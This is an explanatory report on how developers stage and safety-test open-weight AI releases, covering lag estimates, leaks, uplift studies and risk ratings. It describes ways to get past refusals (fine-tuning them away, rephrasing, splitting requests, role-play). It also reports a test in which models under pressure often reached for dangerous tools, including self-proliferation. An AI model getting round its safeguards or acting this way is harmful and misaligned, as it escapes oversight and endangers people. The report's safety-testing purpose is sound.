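# How AI developers decide to release open-weight models: staged access, safety testing and risk thresholds

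## What an open-weight release is and who makes them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Training gradually adjusts the weights over trillions of words until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the finished weights and a fairly short program to do the model's arithmetic has a complete copy of the model.

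A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner. People use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive the reply. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and the main Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some of their models, and for each model they must decide whether to publish, when, after what tests and on what terms. They cannot reverse a release, because other people already have copies of the weights.

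### What a downloader gets

The download is a set of very large files. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. The software directory TrustList, in *Ergo*, lists it in three versions of 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes. These sizes roughly match storing each weight in two bytes, one byte or half a byte, which would take 2.2 terabytes, 1.1 terabytes or 550 gigabytes. Storing each weight less precisely, known as quantisation, makes the model somewhat less accurate but lets it run on cheaper machines.

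Even the smallest version of Ergo needs several specialised chips working together, but most downloads are of far smaller models. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reported on a survey by Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for 1%. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less before. It lists this result in *Open-weight models*.

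Anyone who has the files can run the model offline, look at its internal calculations and pass copies on. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past customer letters or text in a language that the original handles badly. Fine-tuning needs a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it can also remove a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests, sometimes when nobody intended it.

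Developers quickly produce many altered copies of open-weight models. They have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网.

### From closed to fully open

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that include the training data and training code along with the weights. Someone with only the weights can run and modify the model but can't rebuild it or know for certain what data it was trained on. Lambert counts Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute Ai2, as open source. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data.

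The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI, which asks for an account of a model's training data. In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with this account (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

The labels in Epoch AI's database of models show the range of access fairly well. At one end are unreleased systems, such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician when it was listed. Next come models that people can use only through the developer's own product, then models with an API, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are followed by models with public weights, first those whose licences restrict use and then those without such restrictions. Fully open releases, in Lambert's sense, go further still. Some developers also use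 gated access, which requires people to apply or accept terms before downloading the weights.

These labels apply to individual models, and one company can offer different models with different levels of access. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 and two months later offered the bigger Qwen3-Max only through an API. Meta offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026 and released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October.

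### What the developer gives up and what others gain

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They started with an earlier framework for advanced AI in general and found that many of its protocols assumed the developer could still restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control in these three respects.

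After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor how the model is used on other people's computers or trace a harmful use to the person responsible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice that a customer keeps asking for help with malware and close the account. Tse and colleagues concede that closed developers have only a narrow view of what their customers eventually do with the output, so release removes a partial safeguard.

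The developer also cannot correct an open-weight model for all users at once, as it can with a hosted model. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, and every application built on the old version keeps the flaw until its maker fixes it.

Finally, the developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whereas it can switch off a hosted one within the hour if a serious danger comes to light. Tse and colleagues note that this makes release irreversible, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. A developer that sells a hosted version of its open model retains all three powers over that version, but users can avoid them by downloading the weights.

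The benefits of release come from the same loss of control. Outside researchers can study the model directly, which helps with interpretability research, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers. This research needs access to the weights and the activity inside the model, which an API does not usually give. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims without the developer's permission.

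Users gain privacy because a hospital or ministry can run the model on its own premises without sending its records to anyone. Running a model locally also helps where there is no internet connection. In an example from Mozilla's report, farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone.

Lower cost also attracts users to open models. 凤凰网 reports a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, against $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 also scored higher in one test of web-page design, though that test is narrow. Companies can also build a product on an open model without paying for the original training.

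The broadest argument for open weights is that they spread power over AI more widely. If only a few firms hold capable models, those firms decide who may use them and for what. Open weights let other companies and smaller countries build, test and govern AI themselves. Z.ai and Mozilla both have a stake in openness, but the OECD's *AI openness*, written for governments, lists much the same benefits.

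### Who releases open weights

Five large open models came out within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and the American start-up Reflection AI followed with Beam a day later (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The French company Mistral had released Mistral Large 4 by the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), and Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026).

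| Developer | Country | Latest notable open release | Weights public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open (816 billion weights) | 15 October 2026 | Marshall |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion) | by 29 October 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Google | US | Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4-Pro | by September 2026 | Mozilla |
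| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Raschka |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Lambert |
| Reflection AI | US | Beam (501 billion) | 16 October 2026 | Marshall |
| Amazon | US | Ergo (1.1 trillion) | 1 December 2026 | Amazon |
| Thinking Machines Lab | US | Inkling 2 Small | by 1 December 2026 | Amazon |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion) | by July 2026 | 华尔街见闻 |

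The table includes the seven other open models that Amazon compared with Ergo at its launch. The Google and OpenAI entries are the oldest. In a late October 2026 review of open-model licences, Lambert still used Gemma 4 as the example for Google and gpt-oss for OpenAI. Mistral has released a newer but much smaller model, Clipstral, for image and text search, which the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI listed under *Open source* at the end of November.

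Few large American open models came out in the months before the autumn releases. In five of the first seven months of 2026, no original open model from the United States reached 130 billion weights, while the largest Chinese release of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. Most American open models above 100 billion weights in that period were adaptations of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reported. By the companies' own scores, neither Muse Spark Open nor Beam, both released in the autumn, matched the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line.

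### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers and governments often judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, if anyone can already use a cheap closed model to write a certain kind of phishing email, releasing the weights of a model that writes it no better adds little risk. The OECD recommends this comparison but warns that repeating it against ever more permissive baselines can slowly raise the tolerance for harm. Closed models are the usual baseline, so the size of their lead over open-weight models matters a good deal, but estimates of it differ.

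Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lag the best models of any kind by four months on average. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. This rule is lenient, and the lag would be six months if Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

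Raschka's figures, from 3 December 2026, are the newest. They use a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and a simpler rule, which counts the days from when a closed model with an equal or better score was first on the market to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release, and Ergo was 175 days behind. The lag is lowest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. By 3 December Kimi, still the leading open model, was 93 days behind. Earlier releases do not suggest that the lag has narrowed steadily: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

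Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap between open and closed models at two to five months, according to 凤凰网, based on when each reached similar scores on a combined leaderboard called AI World.

Mozilla instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, using data from METR, an independent evaluator. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimated that the task length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model should handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. For open models, Mozilla estimated a faster doubling time of 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it lasted. Epoch's figures suggest that the gap is widening,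 since its average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

All these estimates rely on public benchmarks, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. Epoch suggests that their developers may be tuning them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In Amazon's launch figures for Ergo, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, while Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's own unpublished programming tasks, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Amazon chose those tasks and was selling Ergo, but it had no obvious reason to favor Opus.

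The lag also depends on the skill. It looks longer than the general average for hacking, one of the abilities that worries governments most. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyber tasks, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. That model performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier tests of open models had shown lags of six to ten months.

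These comparisons all use closed models that their developers have released or at least previewed. The leading laboratories hold back some of their strongest models, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

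## In what order developers give access

Staged release means widening access in steps. A developer may publish the weights of a weaker model while keeping its strongest one closed. It may also release small versions of a model before large ones, give selected users the weights first, or run a hosted service for a while before publishing the weights. Many releases combine two of these approaches. Since nobody can recall published weights, the steps before publication are the developer's last chance to find a problem and withhold the model. The value of each step depends on how much the developer can learn from it and whether the developer still controls the next one.

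### By size

OpenAI carried out the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019. The model, GPT-2, could write coherent paragraphs. On 14 February OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because it feared malicious uses. It released a much smaller version, with 124 million weights, as an experiment in responsible disclosure. A version with 355 million weights followed in May and one with 774 million on 20 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November.

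Each pause between releases gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study one version before a stronger one came out. OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, and it published the legal agreement for such partnerships so that other developers could reuse it.

The most useful result came from Cornell University, where researchers asked readers how credible they found news articles written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it thought too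 low to rely on alone. OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months, but this is little evidence about the full model, which only a few partners had. The readers' ratings did let OpenAI estimate roughly how much more credible the full model's articles would be before it published the model.

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger language models had appeared since August, but it kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from. By then, the delay no longer kept the capability from anyone who could download a rival model.

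Some developers followed OpenAI's example for a time. OpenAI noted in its August follow-up that the start-up AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator HAIM, explaining that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and a similar model called Grover.

Staging by size also depends on a small version being a fair preview of a large one. This was true of GPT-2, because OpenAI trained all four versions in much the same way on the same text. It is less true now, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, and a recent small model can outperform an older one many times its size.

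Meta trained versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights, and on 18 July 2023 it published all of them except the 34-billion one. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta explained that it was delaying this version because it had not had enough time to red-team it. Red-teaming means attacking a model with the tricks a malicious user might try, to find out where its safeguards fail. Meta released the larger 70-billion version because it had already finished red-teaming it.

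Meta never released the general-purpose Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters. On 24 August, 37 days after the Llama 2 release, it published Code Llama, a family of programming models that included a 34-billion-parameter version built on the withheld weights. Developers have seldom said publicly that they were holding back a finished model for lack of safety testing. The decision did Meta fairly little harm, since anyone who wanted a Llama 2 model could choose from three other sizes.

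### By user

Meta tried to restrict the first LLaMA to researchers. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. It considered applications one at a time from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. Successful applicants received the model's weights and could use them only for noncommercial research.

A developer that chooses its users knows who has the model. It can ask them to report flaws, and it can admit more people if the first group finds nothing alarming. But every recipient of the files can pass them on. On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone posted the model's weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

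Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA and kept its application process, which it said still balanced responsibility with openness. By 10 March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. Fortune (2026) dates Meta's open-weight Llama family to February 2023, although Meta planned a much narrower release that month.

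This kind of staging is less likely to prevent a leak as the group grows. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA.

Mistral lost control of a model in the same way in January 2024, when an employee of an early-access customer leaked a quantised copy. It appeared on Hugging Face under the name "miqu", and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed where it came from. A developer can avoid this by giving early users access only through its own servers.

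Since Llama 2, Meta has not selected individual researchers for access. To download a Llama model, a user enters details such as name, country and employer in a form on Meta's website or Hugging Face and accepts the licence. Approval is usually quick. Other people have reposted many of the same weights without a form, so the form does not stop anyone who wants to avoid it. It gives Meta a list of people who accepted its terms, which may help in a legal dispute, but Meta does not use the list to decide whether to widen access.

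Mistral did not ask users for their names in 2023. On 27 September, five months after its founding, it released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a torrent link on the social network X. It released Mixtral 8x7B on 8 December through another link with no description, and published its announcement three days later. People had used a torrent to get around Meta's access policy in March, whereas Mistral chose to release its models this way. As a result, it had no record of who had the files and no earlier group of users to learn from.

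### By form of access

A developer that first offers a model as a hosted service can learn how people get around its safeguards, and can delay releasing the weights if it finds a serious problem.

Mistral had usually released the weights of its open models without a public preview first. It released the weights of Mistral Large 3 when it announced the model on 2 December 2025 (Mistral, 2025), and did the same for the smaller Mistral Small 4 on 16 March 2026 (Mistral, 2026). But for Mistral Large 4, it opened a public preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month.

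In the meantime, Mistral wrote, cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model in real-world settings. They would get a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, while the public used the ordinary one. Mistral was therefore also staging access by user. Testing the less moderated version was more informative because people who download weights can remove a model's refusals themselves.

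*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave 27 October as the planned release date for the model's weights. The weights appeared on 29 October, 23 days after the preview.

Mistral changed the model considerably in those 23 days. Guided by customer feedback, it continued reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Stanciuc reported that early testers had wanted more control over how long the model reasons before answering, so Mistral added low and medium settings and made the existing high setting 50% more efficient. Mistral says the model's score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41% and its refusal rate for harmful cyber requests rose from 95% to 97%. A combined coding score fell from 49.8% to 48%, but the two figures may not be comparable because the first came from a private run before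 the test's public launch.

Mistral therefore used what it learned from the preview to improve the model, but those improvements make the red-teaming harder to interpret. The partners and authorities began with one version, and the public received one with three more weeks of training, much of it in coding and cybersecurity, where they were looking for danger. A developer can solve this by freezing the model and repeating the most important tests on the final weights, but that takes longer.

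Three weeks is also a short time in which to discover misuse. Someone who plans to break into a company's network has no reason to use the model on Mistral's servers, where Mistral can watch, if the weights are due at the end of the month. Before the outside testers finished, Mistral had already promised to release the weights. It could have broken the promise after a bad result, with some damage to its reputation, but an announced date makes postponement harder.

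Reflection AI left an even shorter gap between announcement and release with Beam. According to Franzen, it announced the model on 5 October, and it released the weights on 16 October. Meta had published Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, pointed out that Meta had released the weights of a stronger model before Reflection and Mistral could release the weights of the models they had announced. When a rival does this, other developers have more to lose by waiting.

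Hosted trials of any length are also limited because users get the model with whatever filters and monitoring the developer has added, and they usually cannot fine-tune it freely. The trials therefore show how safe the service is, and what people do with the bare weights may be much less safe.

### By generation

Google, OpenAI and Meta all sell closed models stronger than the ones they give away. The simplest way for such a company to stage access is to release weights only for models weaker than the closed ones it already has.

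Google has kept two families of models from the start. It has never published the weights of a Gemini model, but it builds the smaller Gemma models from the same research and publishes theirs. It released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024, 77 days after it introduced Gemini. The largest Gemma had 27 billion weights in the second and third generations and has 31 billion in the fourth. When Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026, Google was already offering a closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The following week, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) compared Meta's new model with Gemini 3.1 Pro and other closed models.

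Google can use what it learns from Gemini's many users when it trains and tests Gemma. These lessons are indirect because Gemma is a separate model and may fail in different ways.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the planned release on 31 March 2025 and in June moved it to later in the summer. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again, without a new date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them. OpenAI released the models on 5 August. By then it had also trained the larger one for harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become.

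OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, on 7 August. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini in reasoning. OpenAI had been selling o4-mini since 16 April, so it had almost four months of experience with a closed model of similar ability when it published the gpt-oss weights. It had no public trial of gpt-oss itself, so what it learned about that model before release came from its own staff and the outsiders it consulted.

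Meta gave access in more stages in 2026. It had published the weights of its Llama models, up to Llama 4 in April 2025, then reorganised its AI work and started the Muse family.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's app and website; private API preview |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Hosted; Meta began selling access that month |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Hosted, in the programming tool Muse Code |
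| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Weights public |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted; weights undecided |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Hosted |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights public |

Only selected partners could use the first Muse Spark through an API. Kahn called it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Fortune (2026) reported the release of version 1.1 in July. The date for version 1.2 comes from Enterprise DNA, a company that teaches data skills.

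Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year, on 10 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), it has 30 billion weights, and Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes so that it would run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse, meaning that it trained a small model on a larger one's outputs. The open version of Muse Spark that Meta published in October has about 27 times as many weights as Glimmer. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, is therefore misleading when it calls Glimmer nearly identical to Spark.

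Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that on the day of the Glimmer release, Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Meta released them a little over nine weeks later. In the meantime, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had released version 1.3 and said it had not decided whether to release that version's weights, though it still planned to release those of 1.2.

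Meta launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, three days before it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Muse Wonder is available through Meta's API and both models are available through Muse Code, but neither has downloadable weights. So when Muse Spark Open came out, Meta had at least two newer generations whose weights it had not released.

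Meta did not say which version of Spark it had released as open weights. Some observers thought it was a version of 1.3 damaged by safety training, because it scored lower than 1.3. Lambert argues it was much more likely 1.2 with extra safety training, in which case the model lost only one point on a combined index of ability. The evidence favours Lambert, since Meta had promised 1.2 all along and the file name of its launch image contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". If he is right, the public could use the model as a service for 71 days before anyone could download it, about three times as long as the wait for Mistral Large 4.

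Meta could study both the model and its successors during those 71 days, but part of what it had learned applied only to the hosted version. In April, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the first Spark was within safe margins "given its deployment context" and attributed the model's refusals partly to guardrails in the surrounding system. Those guardrails stay on Meta's servers when the weights are released. Meta therefore gave the open version additional safety training, and its model card advises anyone who deploys it to add their own guardrails. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven other companies that ran the model for their own customers from the first day.

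Staging by generation lets defenders work with the stronger closed model before attackers get the open one. If a closed Muse Wonder can find all the software flaws that Muse Spark Open can, Meta's customers have had some chance to fix them first. Three days would be a very short head start, but other companies were already selling comparable closed models.

The weakness of keeping open models a generation behind closed ones is that it sets only a relative limit. If the closed models improve quickly, the open ones can also pass a dangerous level while staying a generation behind. This approach also depends on the developer's closed models staying well ahead of its open ones. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would not say whether the company's next, stronger model would be open or closed.

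### How Chinese developers time their weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have often published a model's weights on the same day as the hosted version, as DeepSeek did with R1 on 20 January 2025, Moonshot with Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 and Z.ai with GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025. With a same-day release, the developer can still test the model internally or with invited partners, but it cannot learn from public use before the weights are out.

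DeepSeek made a partial exception before R1. On 20 November 2024 it put R1-Lite-Preview, a smaller reasoning model, on its chat website without releasing the weights, and promised to publish open models later. DeepSeek therefore had 61 days of experience with how the public used a reasoning model before it released R1, though R1 was a different and stronger model.

These companies can instead use a later version to correct faults that users found in an earlier one, though only for people who install it. DeepSeek labels many of its updates by month and day, such as V3-0324 and R1-0528 in 2025. Tests of open models in October 2026 included its V4 Pro 0813 and V4.1 Flash 1017.

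The time between releases varies. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 111 days later, on 4 November. In mid-October, Lambert was already asking why neither company had released anything new.

Alibaba has been more selective. It published most of its Qwen3 models in April 2025 on the day it announced them, but kept its largest models of that year, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. Google similarly releases Gemma but not Gemini, though Alibaba's open models were much larger than Google's. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report, names Qwen3.8-Max among the leading Chinese open-weight models, so the "Max" label no longer seems to mean that a model is closed.

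The intervals below run from the first announcement or public access to the publication of the weights, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Developer | Release | Form of staging | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, 2019 | By size | 264 days from the smallest version to the largest |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, 2025 | By generation | 25 days after the July postponement; two days before GPT-5 |
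| Meta | LLaMA, 2023 | By user | Leak after 7 days |
| Meta | Llama 2 34B, 2023 | By size, for lack of red-teaming | Never released; programming version 37 days after the other sizes |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, 2026 | By form of access and generation | 71 days, if it is version 1.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, 2023 | None | Same day |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B, 2023 | None | Weights 3 days before the announcement |
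| Mistral | Mistral Large 4, 2026 | By form of access, with selected testers | 23 days |
| Google | Gemma, since 2024 | By generation, as a separate family | First Gemma 77 days after Gemini; Gemini weights never released |
| Reflection AI | Beam, 2026 | Announcement first | 11 days |
| DeepSeek | R1, 2025 | Hosted preview of a smaller model | 61 days from the preview |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, 2025 | Largest model closed | Same day for most open versions |
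| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, 2025 | None | Same day |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5, 2025 | None | Same day |

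## Safety tests run on the model as released

Several developers in the table above skipped a hosted trial, so before publication they could learn about a model's dangers only from tests by their own staff and invited outsiders. Most of these tests use the version the public will get, with its trained refusals in place. A few developers also test versions with the refusals removed, which better shows what an attacker could do.

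### What the tests measure

The cheapest safety test to run is a refusal test. The tester sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a person or another model marks each reply as a refusal or help. The share of requests that get help is the attack success rate. Testers also send harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

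A low attack success rate is reassuring for people who use the model unmodified, including customers of companies that host it. It is weak evidence that the model will resist someone who downloads the weights to do harm, because that person can fine-tune the refusals away or rephrase a request thousands of times.

Red-teamers look for failures that a fixed list of test prompts misses. They change their approach after each refusal, spread a request over many messages or hide it in a role-play, and some use another model to generate attacks. They can show that a weakness exists, but if they find none, the model may be robust or they may have lacked time or skill. If someone finds a weakness after the weights are released, the developer can't fix it in copies already downloaded.

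Dangerous-capability benchmarks measure what a model can do. WMDP, for example, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text.

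These benchmarks suit open weights better than refusal tests do, because fine-tuning that removes refusals usually leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. But a score is only a lower bound on what downloaders can get from the model, since they may give it better tools, more attempts or further training. Refusals can hide ability if the tester counts them as wrong answers. A model that answers written questions about a laboratory procedure may still be little help to a beginner trying to carry it out.

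Uplift studies deal with that last problem by testing people. Researchers give people a risky task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and let only some of them use the model. The difference in performance between the two groups is a fairly direct measure of marginal risk if the people without the model can still use the internet and other tools. But these studies are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small.

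Some newer tests measure how a model behaves when it acts on its own. Researchers at the University of Maryland built one with 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. They put the model under pressure, such as by limiting its resources, and record whether it tries to use a dangerous tool. Models often did, even when they lacked the ability to carry out the action, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Meta's Muse Spark did so less than other leading models. Such a result is reassuring about accidents, but anyone who downloads a model can train it to behave differently.

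### Meta's uplift studies of Llama 3

Meta published two uplift studies in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. The cyber study had 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each volunteer attempted two different simulated attacks of similar difficulty. They could use the internet but no language model for the first, and both the internet and Llama 3 405B for the second.

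In a companion paper, *CyberSecEval 3*, Meta reported that novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Meta concluded that the model gave no significant uplift over the internet alone.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit to novices. With 31 people each tested under both conditions, it had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about half a standard deviation (2.8/√31) of the differences between each person's two scores, and would probably have missed anything much smaller. Everyone also used the model second, after practising on the first challenge, which should have made the model look more helpful than it was. If the second challenge was harder, it would have had the opposite effect. Meta could have measured these effects with a separate group that did both challenges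 without the model.

Meta also had the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions attempt a ransomware attack unaided. Each model ran commands on one virtual machine, read the output and tried to break into another machine that had known security flaws. Both models were good at finding open ports and active services, but the smaller model failed to break in on all 20 of its attempts and the larger on all 23.

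Meta's study of chemical and biological weapons was better designed. Participants worked in teams of two and had either no formal training or some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, from acquiring the agent to producing, weaponising and delivering it. Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers and the ability to run code. These additions made the test more realistic for an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can connect similar tools.

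Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan on criteria including scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts score independently, see one another's reasoning and revise their scores. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. It judged the added risk from release to be low.

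Meta used a power analysis to choose the sample size, but the Llama 3 paper doesn't give the number of teams, so readers can't work out how large an effect the study might have missed. The teams also produced only documents, and a model that helps someone rescue a failed experiment could be dangerous even if it doesn't improve a written plan much.

In April 2025, Meta described its chemical, biological and cyber testing of Llama 4 in the model card but gave no scores. The Llama 3 results are now useful mainly as an example of how to run such a study. Meta reached a much less reassuring conclusion about its next family of models.

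### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta published only a summary of its safety tests when it launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The Decoder noted in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* that a full report was still to come. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Muse Spark was then a closed model, so Meta could still have restricted it if readers had found a serious gap in the tests. The report for version 1.1 is dated 9 July, the day Meta released that version.

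In both reports, Meta rates the risk of the model before safeguards and of the product with safeguards on. "High" means that the model could substantially contribute to a scenario with a catastrophic outcome. After safeguards, Meta rated both versions "moderate or lower" in every domain. The ratings before safeguards, which are more relevant to open weights, appear below with Meta's ratings for its small open model, Muse Glimmer.

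| Domain | Muse Spark 1.0, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Muse Glimmer, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Likely high | High | Moderate or lower |
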